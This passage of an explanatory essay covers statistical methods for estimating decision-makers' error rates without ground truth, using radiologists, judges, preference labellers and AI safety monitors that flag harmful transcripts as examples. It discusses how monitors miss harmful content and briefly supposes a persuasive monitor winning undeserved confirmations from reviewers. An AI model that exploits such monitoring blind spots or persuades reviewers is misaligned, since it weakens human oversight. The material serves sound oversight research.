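The test can reject equal skill but cannot confirm it. For example, a monitor that flagged 10% and missed 2.9% would have a slope against B of −0.025. That is well inside the range, even though its four extra flags per hundred would catch almost nothing.

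According to Microeconomic Insights' *The role of diagnostic skill*, a plain-language summary of the radiologist study, a radiologist who both diagnoses and misses more cases than another must be less skilled. The full paper adds the condition that all radiologists can be ranked by skill. One radiologist might be better at spotting faint pneumonia and another at clearing healthy patients, in which case their curves cross and neither is more skilled overall.

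### Radiologists who diagnose more and miss more

Chan and colleagues applied the test to emergency departments run by the Veterans Health Administration, the US health system for military veterans. An X-ray there usually goes to whichever radiologist is on duty, so they compared radiologists after adjusting for location, hour, weekday and month. They started with about 5.5 million chest X-rays from 1999 to 2015. They excluded some of these, including those of patients who had had another emergency X-ray in the previous 30 days and those read by radiologists with fewer than 100 cases. This left 4,663,840 X-rays read by 3,199 radiologists.

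A flag is a pneumonia diagnosis recorded within 12 hours of the X-ray order. Of the diagnosed patients, 92.6% received a suitable antibiotic, and after treatment it is often impossible to tell whether a patient had pneumonia. A miss is a patient who left without the diagnosis but received it at a Veterans Health Administration facility within ten days. Because the treating doctor helps make the diagnosis, a radiologist's measured skill includes how clearly she reports what she sees.

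The researchers made two corrections to measure radiologists' errors more accurately. Doctors order some chest X-rays for unrelated reasons, such as a broken rib, and even a poor radiologist would not diagnose pneumonia from those. The researchers therefore excluded the 33.6% of X-rays for which an algorithm predicted a less than 1% chance of a pneumonia diagnosis. Some patients also develop pneumonia only after the X-ray, and their cases would look like missed diagnoses. The researchers estimated that this happens to 2.6% of at-risk patients who don't have pneumonia when X-rayed.

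After these corrections, moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th raises the chance of a diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. Moving a patient from the 10th to the 90th percentile of miss rates raises the chance of a miss from 0.2% to 1.8%. Even among radiologists with the same diagnosis rate, the miss rate differs by 0.7 percentage points between the 10th and 90th percentiles.

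The radiologists who diagnose more also miss more. In the uncorrected records, every 100 additional diagnoses are associated with about 29 additional misses, a slope of 0.29 with a standard error of 0.03. If the radiologists were equally skilled, misses would fall or stay level as diagnoses rose. Allowing for late-developing pneumonia doesn't change this conclusion, because if recorded misses rise with diagnoses, true misses must too, whatever the size of the allowance.

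Differences between radiologists' patients could produce the same pattern, since a radiologist who received sicker people would both diagnose and miss more cases. To check, Chan and colleagues predicted misses from 77 characteristics of the patient and the X-ray order. Over the full sample, radiologists with higher diagnosis rates got slightly riskier patients, with predicted misses rising by 0.10 points for each one-point rise in the diagnosis rate. The researchers then repeated the analysis in the 44 of 104 local hospital systems where patients' ages did not differ detectably between radiologists. There, predicted misses rose by only 0.02 points, but actual misses rose by 0.34 points, more than in the full sample.

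They also estimated the slope with 1,024 different combinations of control variables, and it never came near zero. Hidden sorting of patients could explain this result only if it were strong and unlike anything in the medical record.

The other weak point is that a miss is noticed only if the patient comes back. The slope stayed positive when the researchers restricted the sample to veterans who got most of their care from the Veterans Health Administration, and when they counted misses only among patients likely to need hospital admission.

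### From a rejected hypothesis to numbers

Rejecting equal skill still leaves S and the amount of variation in skill unknown. To estimate them, Chan and colleagues built a structural model, a set of equations for how each decision comes about. In their model, every patient has a degree of illness that follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and anyone above 1.635 has pneumonia. The radiologist sees only a signal with the same distribution, and its correlation with the true illness, α, measures her skill. She would never be wrong at α = 1 and would be guessing at α = 0.

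She treats a miss as β times as bad as a wrong diagnosis, so she should diagnose whenever the probability of pneumonia exceeds 1 / (1 + β). That gives the cutoff for her signal:

cutoff = [1.635 − z × √(1 − α²)] / α

Here z is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability β / (1 + β). The researchers estimate that β averages 6.7, which means diagnosing anyone with more than a 13% chance of pneumonia. At that β, the formula implies that a radiologist with α = 0.76 diagnoses about 11.8% of at-risk patients, and one with α = 0.93 about 9.5%. The less skilled radiologist is unsure more often and, because misses are so serious, diagnoses more patients, but she still misses more cases. This would explain the positive slope even if every radiologist were making sensible decisions.

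The radiologists' estimated skill has a mean of 0.85, with 10th and 90th percentiles of 0.76 and 0.93. For β, those percentiles are 5.6 and 7.9. When the researchers simulated radiologists who all had average skill, variation in diagnosis rates fell by 39% and variation in miss rates by 78%. When they instead gave everyone the same β, variation in diagnosis rates fell by 29% and variation in miss rates hardly changed.

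The model puts S at 5.1% of at-risk X-rays, or about 3.4% of all X-rays. The average radiologist in the model diagnoses 10.6% of at-risk patients and misses 1.0%. What those two figures say about accuracy depends heavily on S:

| | S = 1.5% (lower bound) | S = 5.1% (model) | S = 7.4% (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | 34% | 81% | 87% |
| False-positive rate | 10.2% | 6.8% | 4.5% |
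| Share of diagnoses that are right | 5% | 39% | 61% |

From the bounds alone, then, one could not say whether radiologists catch a third of pneumonia cases or nearly nine in ten.

Rejecting equal skill requires random assignment and a reliable record of misses, but not normal distributions. The method of bounding S doesn't require normal distributions either, but the figures of 1.5% and 7.4% do, because the researchers first corrected the recorded misses for late-developing pneumonia and took the size of that correction from the model. The 5.1%, the spread of α, the values of β and the 39% and 78% all come from the model. Each radiologist supplies only one point on her ROC curve, and many curves pass through that point. Assuming normal distributions determines which curve is used, and its slope at that point gives β. Another family of curves could fit the same points and give different figures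 for skill and strictness.

Some of the estimates suggest that the model fits imperfectly. For 597 of the 3,199 radiologists, the corrected figures imply catching more than 100% of pneumonia cases, mainly because these radiologists had fewer recorded misses than late-developing pneumonia alone should have produced. Some of this must be due to chance in small caseloads. The researchers plot these radiologists at 100%. The main results held when the researchers changed the sample, the control variables and the share of X-rays set aside as unrelated to pneumonia.

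The policy conclusions also depend on the model. Chan and colleagues warn that making all radiologists use the same cutoff could harm patients, because less skilled radiologists have good reason to diagnose more. In their simulation, the best single cutoff makes outcomes worse by 0.2% of the distance between current practice and perfect diagnosis, with a standard error of 1.5%, so the effect is indistinguishable from zero. The case for improving skill is much stronger. Bringing the least skilled quarter of radiologists up to the 25th percentile of skill would close about 6% of the distance, with a standard error of 1.6%.

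### Why unequal skill undermines judge-assignment designs

Economists also use random assignment to find out how a decision affects people. Some defendants draw a strict judge and others a lenient one, so comparing the two groups can show how detention affects later crime or employment. These judge-assignment designs normally require monotonicity, meaning that the stricter judge would detain everyone the more lenient judge would.

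This assumption fails when skill is unequal. Suppose five of 100 transcripts are harmful. One monitor flags six transcripts, including four of the harmful ones, so it misses one. A stricter but less skilled monitor flags ten, including three of the harmful ones, so it misses two. The stricter monitor must have passed at least one harmful transcript that the other flagged. Attributing the extra miss to the four extra flags would mean that each extra flag causes a quarter of a miss. The same reasoning applied to the radiologists implies that diagnosing pneumonia, and so prescribing antibiotics, makes a patient more likely to return with pneumonia.

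Equal skill isn't enough for monotonicity either, because two equally good radiologists can misread different X-rays. Frandsen, Lefgren and Leslie therefore proposed a weaker condition, average monotonicity. It allows exceptions between particular pairs of judges as long as, for each defendant, the judges who would detain that person are stricter on average than those who wouldn't. But this condition also implies a slope between −1 and 0, so the radiologists violate it too.

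The usual checks would not have caught the problem. Researchers commonly test whether people assigned to a stricter decision-maker are more likely to receive the decision in every subgroup. Chan and colleagues tested this with 16 regressions, splitting patients by age, race, time of arrival and predicted chance of diagnosis, and the radiologists passed every one. Splitting patients by recorded traits reveals little when radiologists differ in how well they read details that appear only on the X-ray.

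*A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (Coulibaly, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stronger check. As judges get stricter, the share of all defendants who are released and have a given later outcome should never rise, and the share who are detained and have that outcome should never fall. If the outcome is misconduct, which only released defendants can commit, the first condition means that neither the share of defendants who are released and then offend (FN) nor the share who are released and behave well (TN) can rise with strictness. The limit on FN keeps the slope at or below 0, and the limit on TN keeps it at or above −1. The test uses more of the data when researchers can also observe the outcome for detained defendants, as with later employment. The paper proves that, without further assumptions, no test can extract more evidence against the design from the same records.

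On court data from a 2018 study by Stevenson, the test rejects the design for robbery, drug selling and drug possession. This could be because judges rank defendants differently, or because they impose different fines or community service. The second would violate the test's assumption that a judge affects later outcomes only through the decision under study.

Extrapolating to S doesn't require monotonicity, as Arnold and colleagues point out, but it does require the right assumption about how skill changes with strictness. A straight line fails badly for the radiologists, who diagnosed pneumonia in about 7% of all patients and had recorded misses of about 2%. A line through that point with a slope of 0.29 predicts almost no misses at zero diagnoses, which would mean that hardly anyone in the emergency department had pneumonia.

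## What random assignment shows when no decision is ever checked

The estimates for investigators, bail judges and radiologists all relied on a record of misses. Labellers and monitors usually leave no such record, because nothing happens later to show that a labeller picked the worse of two responses or that a monitor passed a transcript it should have flagged. The developer then knows only how often each labeller or monitor flags, and that random assignment gave them all the same mix of cases on average. Fischman (2014), in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, argues that data like this can only set limits on the amount of disagreement and error, however many cases it covers. He was writing about judges, whose verdicts can't be checked against an agreed list of correct ones.

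### Too few equations

Each decision-maker's flag rate gives one equation, the identity that links it to S and to that decision-maker's true-positive and false-positive rates. Those two rates are unknown for each decision-maker, and S is a single unknown that they all share. J decision-makers therefore give J equations with 2J + 1 unknowns, so monitors A and B give two equations with five unknowns. Adding a third monitor widens the gap, because it adds one equation and two unknowns. A record of misses would supply a second equation for each monitor, making 2J in all, still one fewer than the number of unknowns. This is why the comparisons in Michigan left only S undetermined.

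Flag rates of 10% and 6% are compatible with very different situations. In this table, wrong flags and misses are shares of all transcripts:

| | S | A's wrong flags | A's misses | B's wrong flags | B's misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is perfect | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| B is perfect | 6% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The original example | 5% | 7% | 2% | 4% | 3% |
| Both flag at random | 5% | 9.5% | 4.5% | 5.7% | 4.7% |

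A is the better monitor in the first row and B is in the second, so the flag rates don't even determine which monitor is better. Collecting more transcripts would only make the estimates of 10% and 6% more precise.

Random assignment reveals even less about errors in preference labels. Fischman gives the example of two judges who each find for the plaintiff half the time. Their rates would be the same whether they agreed on every case, disagreed on every case, or both tossed coins. The same problem arises when labellers compare two responses shown in random order, because a careful labeller and one who clicks at random will both choose the left-hand response about half the time.

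The developer can learn a little more by redefining a flag to mean "the longer response is better". If one labeller then flags 70% of pairs and another flags 50%, they would disagree on at least a fifth of the pairs if both judged every pair. But the developer still can't tell whether the first labeller likes long answers too much or the second likes them too little.

### How often two decision-makers would disagree

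To work out the limits on disagreement, imagine that monitors A and B both read every transcript, and let x be the share that both would flag. A alone would flag P_A − x and B alone would flag P_B − x. Adding these gives the share of transcripts on which they would disagree:

D = P_A + P_B − 2x

Nobody observes x, because each transcript goes to only one monitor. But x can't be larger than the smaller of the two flag rates. It can't be below zero either, or below P_A + P_B − 1, since two sets that add up to more than 100% must overlap. Putting the largest and smallest possible x into the formula gives

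|P_A − P_B| ≤ D ≤ the smaller of P_A + P_B and 2 − P_A − P_B

For A and B, then, disagreement lies between 4% and 16%.

The justices of the US Supreme Court vote on the same cases, so Fischman could compare these limits with how often they actually disagreed. In the 2000 to 2009 terms, Justice Thomas voted in the liberal direction 29% of the time and Justice Ginsburg 62%. Those two rates alone imply only that they disagreed in between 33% and 91% of cases, and the actual figure was 41%.

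Two monitors disagree least when the one that flags more also flags everything the other does. This is the monotonicity condition that the radiologists violated, so actual disagreement will often be above the lower limit. Fischman expects judges to come closer to meeting the condition when all the cases belong to one area of law. He also describes how disagreement could reach the upper limit. If the parties settle all the clear cases before they know who will judge them, the remaining ones may be so evenly balanced that judges share no view of which are stronger. A developer might create the same situation by sending labellers only the pairs of responses that its scoring model rates about equally.

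Dividing the cases by type can raise the lower limit. Suppose half of the transcripts come from coding agents. A flags 18% of these and 2% of the others, while B flags 4% and 8%. The overall flag rates are still 10% and 6%, but the monitors must disagree on at least 14% of the coding transcripts and 6% of the others, so the overall lower limit rises from 4% to 10%. The upper limit stays at 16%. Fischman proves that dividing the cases never loosens the limits, although it may leave them unchanged.

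With more than two decision-makers, the lower limit on average disagreement is the average gap in flag rates across all pairs. The upper limit is harder to work out because at least two of any three people must agree on a yes-or-no decision. Fischman imagines seven judges who decide for the plaintiff in 10%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 35%, 50% and 60% of cases. Two of them picked at random would disagree in between 21% and 50.5% of cases. Disagreement reaches the upper limit if, in every case, either two or three of the seven would decide for the plaintiff.

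### How much error there must be

Disagreement implies error if every case has one right answer, because two people who disagree can't both be right. The minimum amount of error follows from an identity used earlier, P − S = FP − FN. A decision-maker's total error, FP + FN, is at least as large as the difference between its two parts, so

error_j ≥ |P_j − S|

Averaging over all J decision-makers gives

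average error ≥ (1 / J) × the sum of |P_j − S|

S is unknown, so the guaranteed minimum is the smallest value the right-hand side can take. It takes that value when S equals the median flag rate, because the median minimises the average distance to the rates. For Fischman's seven judges, the median is 30% and the average distance from it is 12.9 percentage points. If some judges decide more cases than others, both the median and the average must be weighted by caseload.

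For two monitors with equal caseloads, the minimum average error rate is half the gap between their flag rates, so A and B must be wrong on at least 2% of transcripts on average. In the original example, A is wrong on 9% and B on 7%, so the true average of 8% is four times the minimum. The minimum is so low because wrong flags and misses cancel out in the flag rate. Per hundred transcripts, A's seven wrong flags and two misses raise its flag rate by a net five points, while B's four wrong flags and three misses raise its rate by only one.

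The highest possible average error is 100% minus the minimum, or 98% for A and B. The error would be that high only if nearly every transcript deserved the opposite of the decision it got. Fischman dismisses the upper limit as unrealistic in most applications, though he says a dysfunctional or unjust legal system might approach it.

The lower limit on average error is also weak when flags are rare. If no monitor flags more than 2% of transcripts, the limit cannot exceed 1%, even if the monitors miss every harmful transcript they read.

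It can be much higher where decision-makers differ widely, as Fischman found when he applied the method to asylum claims. He took 2,593 claims by Chinese applicants that the New York Immigration Court decided in 2003. He left out claims that people raised while fighting deportation, because the court may not have assigned those at random. Among the 27 judges with at least 50 cases, one granted asylum in 2% of cases and another in 89%, with the rest spread evenly in between. Two judges picked at random would disagree in between 28.8% and 51.7% of cases. If each claim has one right answer, the judges decided at least 20% of them wrongly. (The minimum falls if some claims have no right answer.)

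Grant rates alone are enough to give this result, but they don't show whether the judges mostly turned away people who qualified or mostly admitted people who didn't, or which judges made the mistakes. The judge with the median grant rate may have been wrong more often than any other judge.

The calculation also depends on counting every case. Applicants were more likely to withdraw or abandon a claim when they were assigned a judge who rarely granted asylum. Researchers often drop such cases, but this would remove more of the weak claims from some judges' records than from others, so the remaining cases would no longer be randomly assigned. Fischman therefore counted withdrawn and abandoned claims as refusals. A developer that lets labellers skip difficult items would face the same problem.

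Chance variation inflates the lower limits on disagreement and error. If two identical monitors each have a true flag rate of 10% and read 100 transcripts, their measured rates will differ by about three percentage points on average, and the formula will count this difference as disagreement and error even though there may be none. The problem is worst when many decision-makers have similar flag rates and few cases each. Fischman estimated the inflation by repeatedly resampling his data and subtracted it, but he warns that the correction may be inadequate in small samples. In the asylum data, allowing for sampling error with a 99% confidence interval lowered the minimum disagreement only from 28.8% to 26.6%.

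Limits this wide are of little use for judging whether a reform has worked. Suppose a developer rewrites its instructions to the monitors, and both flag rates move to 8%. The limits on disagreement change from 4–16% to 0–16%, and the minimum average error falls from 2% to zero. Actual disagreement could still have risen, from 4% of transcripts to 16%. Even a fall in disagreement may not mean fewer errors, because both monitors can make the same mistake.

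### What a second reader adds

The limits are wide because nobody observes how much the two sets of flags overlap. Having two people judge the same items would reveal the overlap directly. A second decision on only the flagged cases also helps, and many organisations already make one.

Norris (2017), in *Judicial Errors*, studied a court that works this way. Claimants refused by Canada's refugee board can appeal to the Federal Court. One judge decides whether the claimant has an arguable case. If so, another judge usually hears the case in full, with argument from both sides but no new evidence. The court assigns judges quasi-randomly in both rounds. If two first-round judges let through the same share of claimants, but second-round judges accept more of one judge's claimants than the other's, the judge with more acceptances must be picking cases that her colleagues find stronger. As Norris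 notes, approval rates alone couldn't distinguish a judge who selected exactly the right claimants from one who approved the same number by flipping coins.

For example, suppose a reviewer rereads everything monitors A and B flag, without knowing which monitor flagged it. Per hundred transcripts, she confirms two of A's ten flags and four of B's six. Her opinion divides the transcripts into two types, just as the split between coding agents and other traffic did. Among the transcripts she would confirm, A flags two and B flags four, so they must disagree on at least two. Among those she would reject, A flags eight and B flags two, so they must disagree on at least six. The minimum disagreement is therefore 8% instead of 4%.

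A second reader raises the minimum only if one monitor has more confirmed flags and the other has more rejected ones. In the original example, an accurate second reader would confirm three of A's flags and two of B's, and reject seven of A's and four of B's. A has more of both, so the gaps of one and three add up to the same 4% as before.

To get single figures instead of limits, Norris built a model in which each judge sees the strength of a case with some error. In this model, two judges who approve the same share of claimants disagree on 13% of all claimants, which Norris (2018), in *Three Essays in Applied Microeconomics*, describes as roughly halfway between perfect consistency and coin-flipping. An equally strict colleague would reject 58% of the average judge's approvals. The limits based on approval rates alone would allow two equally strict judges to agree on every claimant. The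 model also implies that 19.4% of all refused claimants would win if everyone got a full hearing, compared with about 6% under the current system.

These estimates depend on the assumed shape of the judges' errors. A later version of the research drops the model and works only with limits. It finds disagreement in at least 17% of all appeals, about two and a half times the minimum from existing methods. The average approval rate is only 14%, so this is a lot of disagreement. If two judges each approved 14% of claimants and disagreed about 17%, they would both approve only 5.5%, and each would turn down about 60% of the people the other approved. Two judges approving 14% at random would disagree about 24%. (The 17% and the earlier 13% don't conflict, because the 13% applies only to judges who approve equally often.)

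Still, a second reader only gives another opinion. To check his measures, Norris surveyed refugee lawyers about the judges' ability, and their answers matched his estimates fairly well. This agreement is some reassurance that consistency is related to quality, but the lawyers' views aren't ground truth either.

AI companies whose reviewers reread flagged transcripts may already have the records for a similar analysis, provided they assign transcripts to their monitors at random and send all the flagged ones to the same pool of reviewers. The reviewers would also have to judge each transcript before seeing the monitor's written explanation. Otherwise, a persuasive monitor could get more of its flags confirmed than an accurate one.

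### Recovering both error rates without checking anything

*Using a Special Regressor to Identify Type I and Type II Error* (Kanaya and Taylor, 2026) shows how to calculate both error rates, not just limits on them, from one decision-maker's records, without a list of mistakes or random assignment. The method needs a measurable feature of each case, V, that satisfies two conditions. First, practically no case deserves a flag at one extreme of V, and practically every case does at the other. Second, V makes no difference to the chance of a flag among cases that deserve one, or among cases that don't.

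Let S(v) be the share of deserving cases among those where V equals v. The second condition keeps the two error rates the same at every v, so

flag rate at v = false-positive rate + (true-positive rate − false-positive rate) × S(v)

When S(v) is 0, the last term disappears and the flag rate equals the false-positive rate. When S(v) is 1, the false-positive rates cancel and the flag rate equals the true-positive rate. Monitor A's flag rate would rise from 7.4% (its false-positive rate) at one end of V to 60% (its true-positive rate) at the other, and the developer could read off both.

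Kanaya and Taylor tried this on 652,746 trials in Virginia's General District Courts, where judges decide minor criminal cases without a jury. A flag is a conviction, and V is the average amount per year that the defendant was fined for crimes after the trial. They assume that a defendant who was later fined heavily was almost certainly guilty in the earlier trial too, and that the judge couldn't have been influenced by fines that didn't exist yet. Among defendants with the heaviest later fines, judges acquitted about 18% of those on traffic charges and between 32% and 42% of those on charges of violence, depending on race and sex. If all these defendants were guilty, those are the rates of wrongful acquittal.

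The other extreme doesn't work. Plenty of people who never pay another fine were guilty of the offence they stood trial for, so the conviction rate among them isn't the rate of wrongful conviction. Kanaya and Taylor therefore made a different assumption. As later fines increase, the conviction rate rises, and at some level of fines it rises fastest. They assumed that exactly half of the defendants at that level are guilty. With S(v) at one half, the equation can be rearranged to give

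false-positive rate = 2 × (conviction rate at that level) − true-positive rate

The resulting estimates of how often judges convict innocent defendants are hard to believe. They range from 42% for white men charged with violence to 70% for Black men on traffic charges. The same method gives a conviction rate of about 82% for guilty Black men on traffic charges, so judges would hardly be telling the guilty from the innocent in those cases.

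Kanaya and Taylor call the rates very high and advise against putting much weight on them. One explanation they offer is that their sample leaves out people whose cases a judge dismissed before trial, so the innocent defendants who remain may be those with unusually strong evidence against them. The other is that their assumptions may be wrong. An obvious one to question is that half of the defendants are guilty at the level of fines where the conviction rate rises fastest. For Black men on traffic charges, the estimates imply a conviction rate of 76% at that level. If 80% of the defendants there were guilty, instead of 50%, the same figures would give a wrongful conviction rate of 50%. If 90% were guilty, it would be about 18%. The court records don't show which of these shares is right.

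The estimates of wrongful acquittal are better supported, but they could be too high or too low. Kanaya and Taylor found that the conviction rate stops rising once later fines are high enough, as it would if every defendant beyond that point were guilty. It would also stop rising if the guilty share levelled off at 90%, a possibility they have to exclude by assumption. If the share did level off there, and judges convict 20% of innocent defendants, the true rate of wrongful acquittal on traffic charges would be 11% instead of 18%.

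The second condition could also fail. A defendant's manner in court, or a visible gang tattoo, might both sway the judge and predict later offending. Guilty people with heavy later fines would then be easier to convict than other guilty people. The defendants with the heaviest fines would be the guilty people whom judges acquit least often, so the 18% would be a floor on the rate of wrongful acquittals. Kanaya and Taylor treat it as a ceiling in this situation, which seems to be a slip.

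A conviction might also change how much crime a person commits later. The researchers tested this with a judge-assignment design in one county. A conviction appeared to lower later fines by 0.08 standard deviations (standard error 0.19). They call the effect small, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 0.45 to a rise of 0.29, so the test could easily have missed an effect that matters.

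### Could labelling data contain such a variable?

For preference labels, one candidate is the difference in ability between the models that wrote the two responses. If a very strong model wrote the left-hand response and a very weak one wrote the right-hand response, the left one is almost certainly better, and if the models are swapped, the right one is. The first condition is therefore plausible, but the second is not, because such lopsided pairs are easier to judge than close ones. A labeller might choose correctly in 98% of lopsided pairs but only 70% of close ones, and the method would estimate 98% for both.

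Most variables that settle the truth probably have this defect, since whatever makes the answer certain tends to be visible in the case itself. Kanaya and Taylor avoided it by choosing something that happened after the trial. They suggest doing the same elsewhere, for instance by using loan repayments to study credit decisions or later grades to study university admissions. If a labelled response contains code, the number of failures after people start to use it might work in the same way. But many labelled responses are seen only by the labeller, so there are no later events to record. Even when people do use the code, the bugs that cause the most failures may also be the ones a labeller is most likely to notice.

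For monitors, a closer parallel to future fines is later misconduct from the same user account. The lower extreme, accounts with no later misconduct, might nearly work for estimating a monitor's false-positive rate. If only 1% of transcripts from these accounts were harmful, monitor A would flag 7.9% of those transcripts, close to its true false-positive rate of 7.4%. The gain is modest, though. Any monitor that does better than guessing has a false-positive rate below its overall flag rate, so A's 10% flag rate already sets an upper limit.

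The upper extreme gives a poor estimate of the true-positive rate, because even a user who keeps breaking the rules will have many harmless conversations. If 30% of the transcripts from the worst accounts were harmful, monitor A would flag about 23% of all the transcripts from those accounts. A developer who took this for the true-positive rate would be far below the real figure of 60%.

Synthetic attacks would supply the upper extreme, since every one is harmful by design, but the second condition would again require them to be as hard to spot as real attacks. To check that, the developer would need a collection of real attacks, including some that the monitor had missed.

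## Estimating error rates from several labels on the same case

Fischman's limits on error are wide because each case goes to only one decision-maker. Statisticians who study diagnostic tests often have several raters judge the same cases instead, and they hold that this overlap can reveal error rates that random assignment can't. With three raters, the pattern of agreement is enough to calculate S and every rater's true-positive and false-positive rates, even if nobody ever finds out which cases deserved a flag. The calculation assumes conditional independence, which means that among cases with the same true answer, one rater's error doesn't make another's more or less likely.

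### What disagreement alone guarantees

A weaker result doesn't need that assumption. If each case has one right answer, one of two people is wrong whenever they disagree, and both may be wrong when they agree. Therefore

average error = ½ × share of cases on which they disagree + share on which both are wrong

The second term can't be negative, so the average error rate is at least half the disagreement rate. If two labellers agree on 73% of choices between two responses, they disagree on 27%, so their average error rate is at least 13.5%.

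To get an estimate instead of a minimum, one has to say how often both are wrong. Suppose the two labellers have the same error rate, e, whichever response is better, and make their mistakes independently. They are then both right on (1 − e)² of the pairs and both wrong on e², so

(1 − e)² + e² = 73%

This gives an e of about 16%. (84% also solves the equation, but it would mean both labellers usually pick the worse response.) Both labellers are wrong on 2.6% of pairs, which accounts for the difference between 13.5% and 16%. If they tend to make the same mistakes, the true error rate is higher.

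Having monitors A and B both read every transcript also raises the minimum possible value of their average error. Their flag rates of 10% and 6% implied only that this average was at least 2%. If the monitors erred independently, they would disagree on 13% of transcripts. That much disagreement implies an average error of at least 6.5%, which is much closer to the true 8%.

In *An Empirical Study into Annotator Agreement, Ground Truth Estimation, and Algorithm Evaluation*, Lampert, Stumpf and Gançarski (2013) use a lower bound on average error that works for any number of raters, which they credit to Smyth. If four of five people say that a pixel in an aerial photograph belongs to a fissure and one says it doesn't, at least one of the five is wrong. Averaging the share of raters in the minority over all items gives the minimum average error. Smyth suggested rejecting data where this minimum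 exceeds 10%. A low minimum doesn't show that the labels are accurate, because raters can make the same mistakes.

### Solving for three raters

Suppose three monitors read the same transcripts. Let J be a monitor's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. A perfect monitor has a J of 1, and one that flags at random has a J of 0.

If the monitors err independently, their flags coincide more often than chance would predict only because all of them are more likely to flag harmful transcripts than harmless ones. For any two monitors, this excess is the covariance of their flags, which is the share of transcripts that both flag minus the product of their flag rates.

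On harmful transcripts, monitor j's flag rate is above its overall rate by (1 − S) × J_j. On harmless ones, it is below by S × J_j. Multiplying these deviations for two monitors, and averaging over harmful and harmless transcripts, gives

Cov(j,k) = S(1 − S)² J_j J_k + (1 − S)S² J_j J_k = S(1 − S) J_j J_k

Doing the same for all three monitors at once gives the third central moment, T, which is the average product of the three deviations:

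T = S(1 − S)³ J_1 J_2 J_3 − (1 − S)S³ J_1 J_2 J_3 = S(1 − S)(1 − 2S) J_1 J_2 J_3

Squaring T and dividing by the product of the three covariances cancels every J:

T² / [Cov(1,2) × Cov(1,3) × Cov(2,3)] = (1 − 2S)² / [S(1 − S)]

The left-hand side comes straight from the counts, and S is the only unknown on the right. Once S is known, the error rates follow:

J_1² = Cov(1,2) × Cov(1,3) / [Cov(2,3) × S(1 − S)]

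false-positive rate = P_1 − S × J_1

true-positive rate = false-positive rate + J_1

For example, suppose that 10% of 10,000 transcripts are harmful. The monitors have true-positive rates of 80%, 70% and 60%, and false-positive rates of 10%, 5% and 2%. On average, their flags would fall like this:

| Flagged by | Transcripts | Harmful transcripts among them |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 337 | 336 |
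| 1 and 2 only | 268 | 224 |
| 1 and 3 only | 161 | 144 |
| 2 and 3 only | 92 | 84 |
| 1 only | 934 | 96 |
| 2 only | 453 | 56 |
| 3 only | 190 | 36 |
| None | 7,565 | 24 |

The developer has the middle column but not the last one. Monitor 1 flags 17% of transcripts and monitor 2 flags 11.5%, so if their flags were independent, they would both flag 1.955% of transcripts. They both flag 6.05%, so their covariance is 0.0605 − 0.01955 = 0.04095. The other two covariances are 0.03654 (monitors 1 and 3) and 0.03393 (monitors 2 and 3), and T is 0.0190. The ratio of T² to the product of the three covariances is 7.11, which gives S = 10%. J_1² is 0.49, so J_1 is 0.7. Monitor 1's false-positive rate is therefore 17% − 10% × 0.7 = 10%, and its true-positive rate is 80%.

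The developer can now work out, without anyone opening a transcript, that about 24 harmful ones got past all three monitors. The methods based on random assignment would need a record of misses to do this.

Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, explain why estimating error rates takes three raters. Three raters produce eight patterns of flags, whose shares must add up to 100%, so the data supply seven independent numbers for seven unknowns (S and two error rates for each rater). That leaves no numbers for testing whether the errors are independent. Two raters supply only three numbers for five unknowns. Four raters supply 15 numbers for nine unknowns, and the six spare numbers allow a test of how well the model fits.

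### Telling the truth from its opposite

The ratio is the same for S and 1 − S, so the counts in the table fit a prevalence of 90% just as well as 10%. If the prevalence were 90%, monitor 1 would flag 10% of harmful transcripts and 80% of harmless ones, and the other monitors would also flag harmless transcripts more often than harmful ones. No amount of data can rule this out, because the two solutions differ only in which group of transcripts is called "harmful".

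To choose between the two solutions, the developer has to assume that one of the monitors is better than chance, with J above zero. The other two must then also be better than chance, because the positive covariances mean that all three Js have the same sign.

A labeller can meet this condition and still make many errors. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested a small language model that accepted 79% of wrong answers as correct. It still met the condition because it accepted a larger share of the right answers, 88%.

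Preference labels are simpler. If a developer shows the two responses in random order, the left-hand one is better half the time, so S is already known. T is then zero, but the developer doesn't need it. For labellers who don't favour either side, the rates at which each pair of them agree are enough:

(2 × accuracy_1 − 1)² = (2 × agreement_12 − 1)(2 × agreement_13 − 1) / (2 × agreement_23 − 1)

Suppose labellers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of pairs, 1 and 3 on 70%, and 2 and 3 on 65%. If their errors are independent, their accuracies are 90%, 80% and 75%. (Again, 10%, 20% and 25% would fit equally well.)

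### Dawid and Skene's algorithm

In practice, there may be dozens of labellers who each judge some of the cases, with more than two possible answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, gave a general method, which they developed for errors in patients' records. Their paper looked at five anaesthetists who had judged whether the same patients were fit for surgery. The algorithm works as follows:

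1. Guess the truth of each case, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and calculate S and each rater's error rates from them.
3. Use those rates to calculate the probability that each case deserves a flag.
4. Recalculate S and the error rates, counting a case with a probability of 5% as one-twentieth of a deserving case and nineteen-twentieths of an undeserving one.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

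Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. For a transcript that only monitor 1 flagged, the calculation is

S × TPR_1 × (1 − TPR_2) × (1 − TPR_3), divided by itself plus (1 − S) × FPR_1 × (1 − FPR_2) × (1 − FPR_3)

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates.

For the three monitors above, majority vote gives an S of 8.6% and true-positive rates of 89%, 81% and 69%. These true-positive rates are too high because each monitor's own vote helps determine the "truth" used to grade it. Only monitor 1 flagged 934 of the transcripts, and majority vote treats all of them as harmless. The algorithm gives each of them a 5% chance of being harmful after one round and a 10% chance after enough rounds. By then, its estimate of S has risen to 10%, and its estimates of the true-positive rates have fallen to 80%, 70% and 60%.

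The procedure, which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure", is designed to find the rates that best fit the labels under the assumption of independence. Those rates are not necessarily the true ones, and a bad first guess can lead to a worse fit or to the mirror-image solution.

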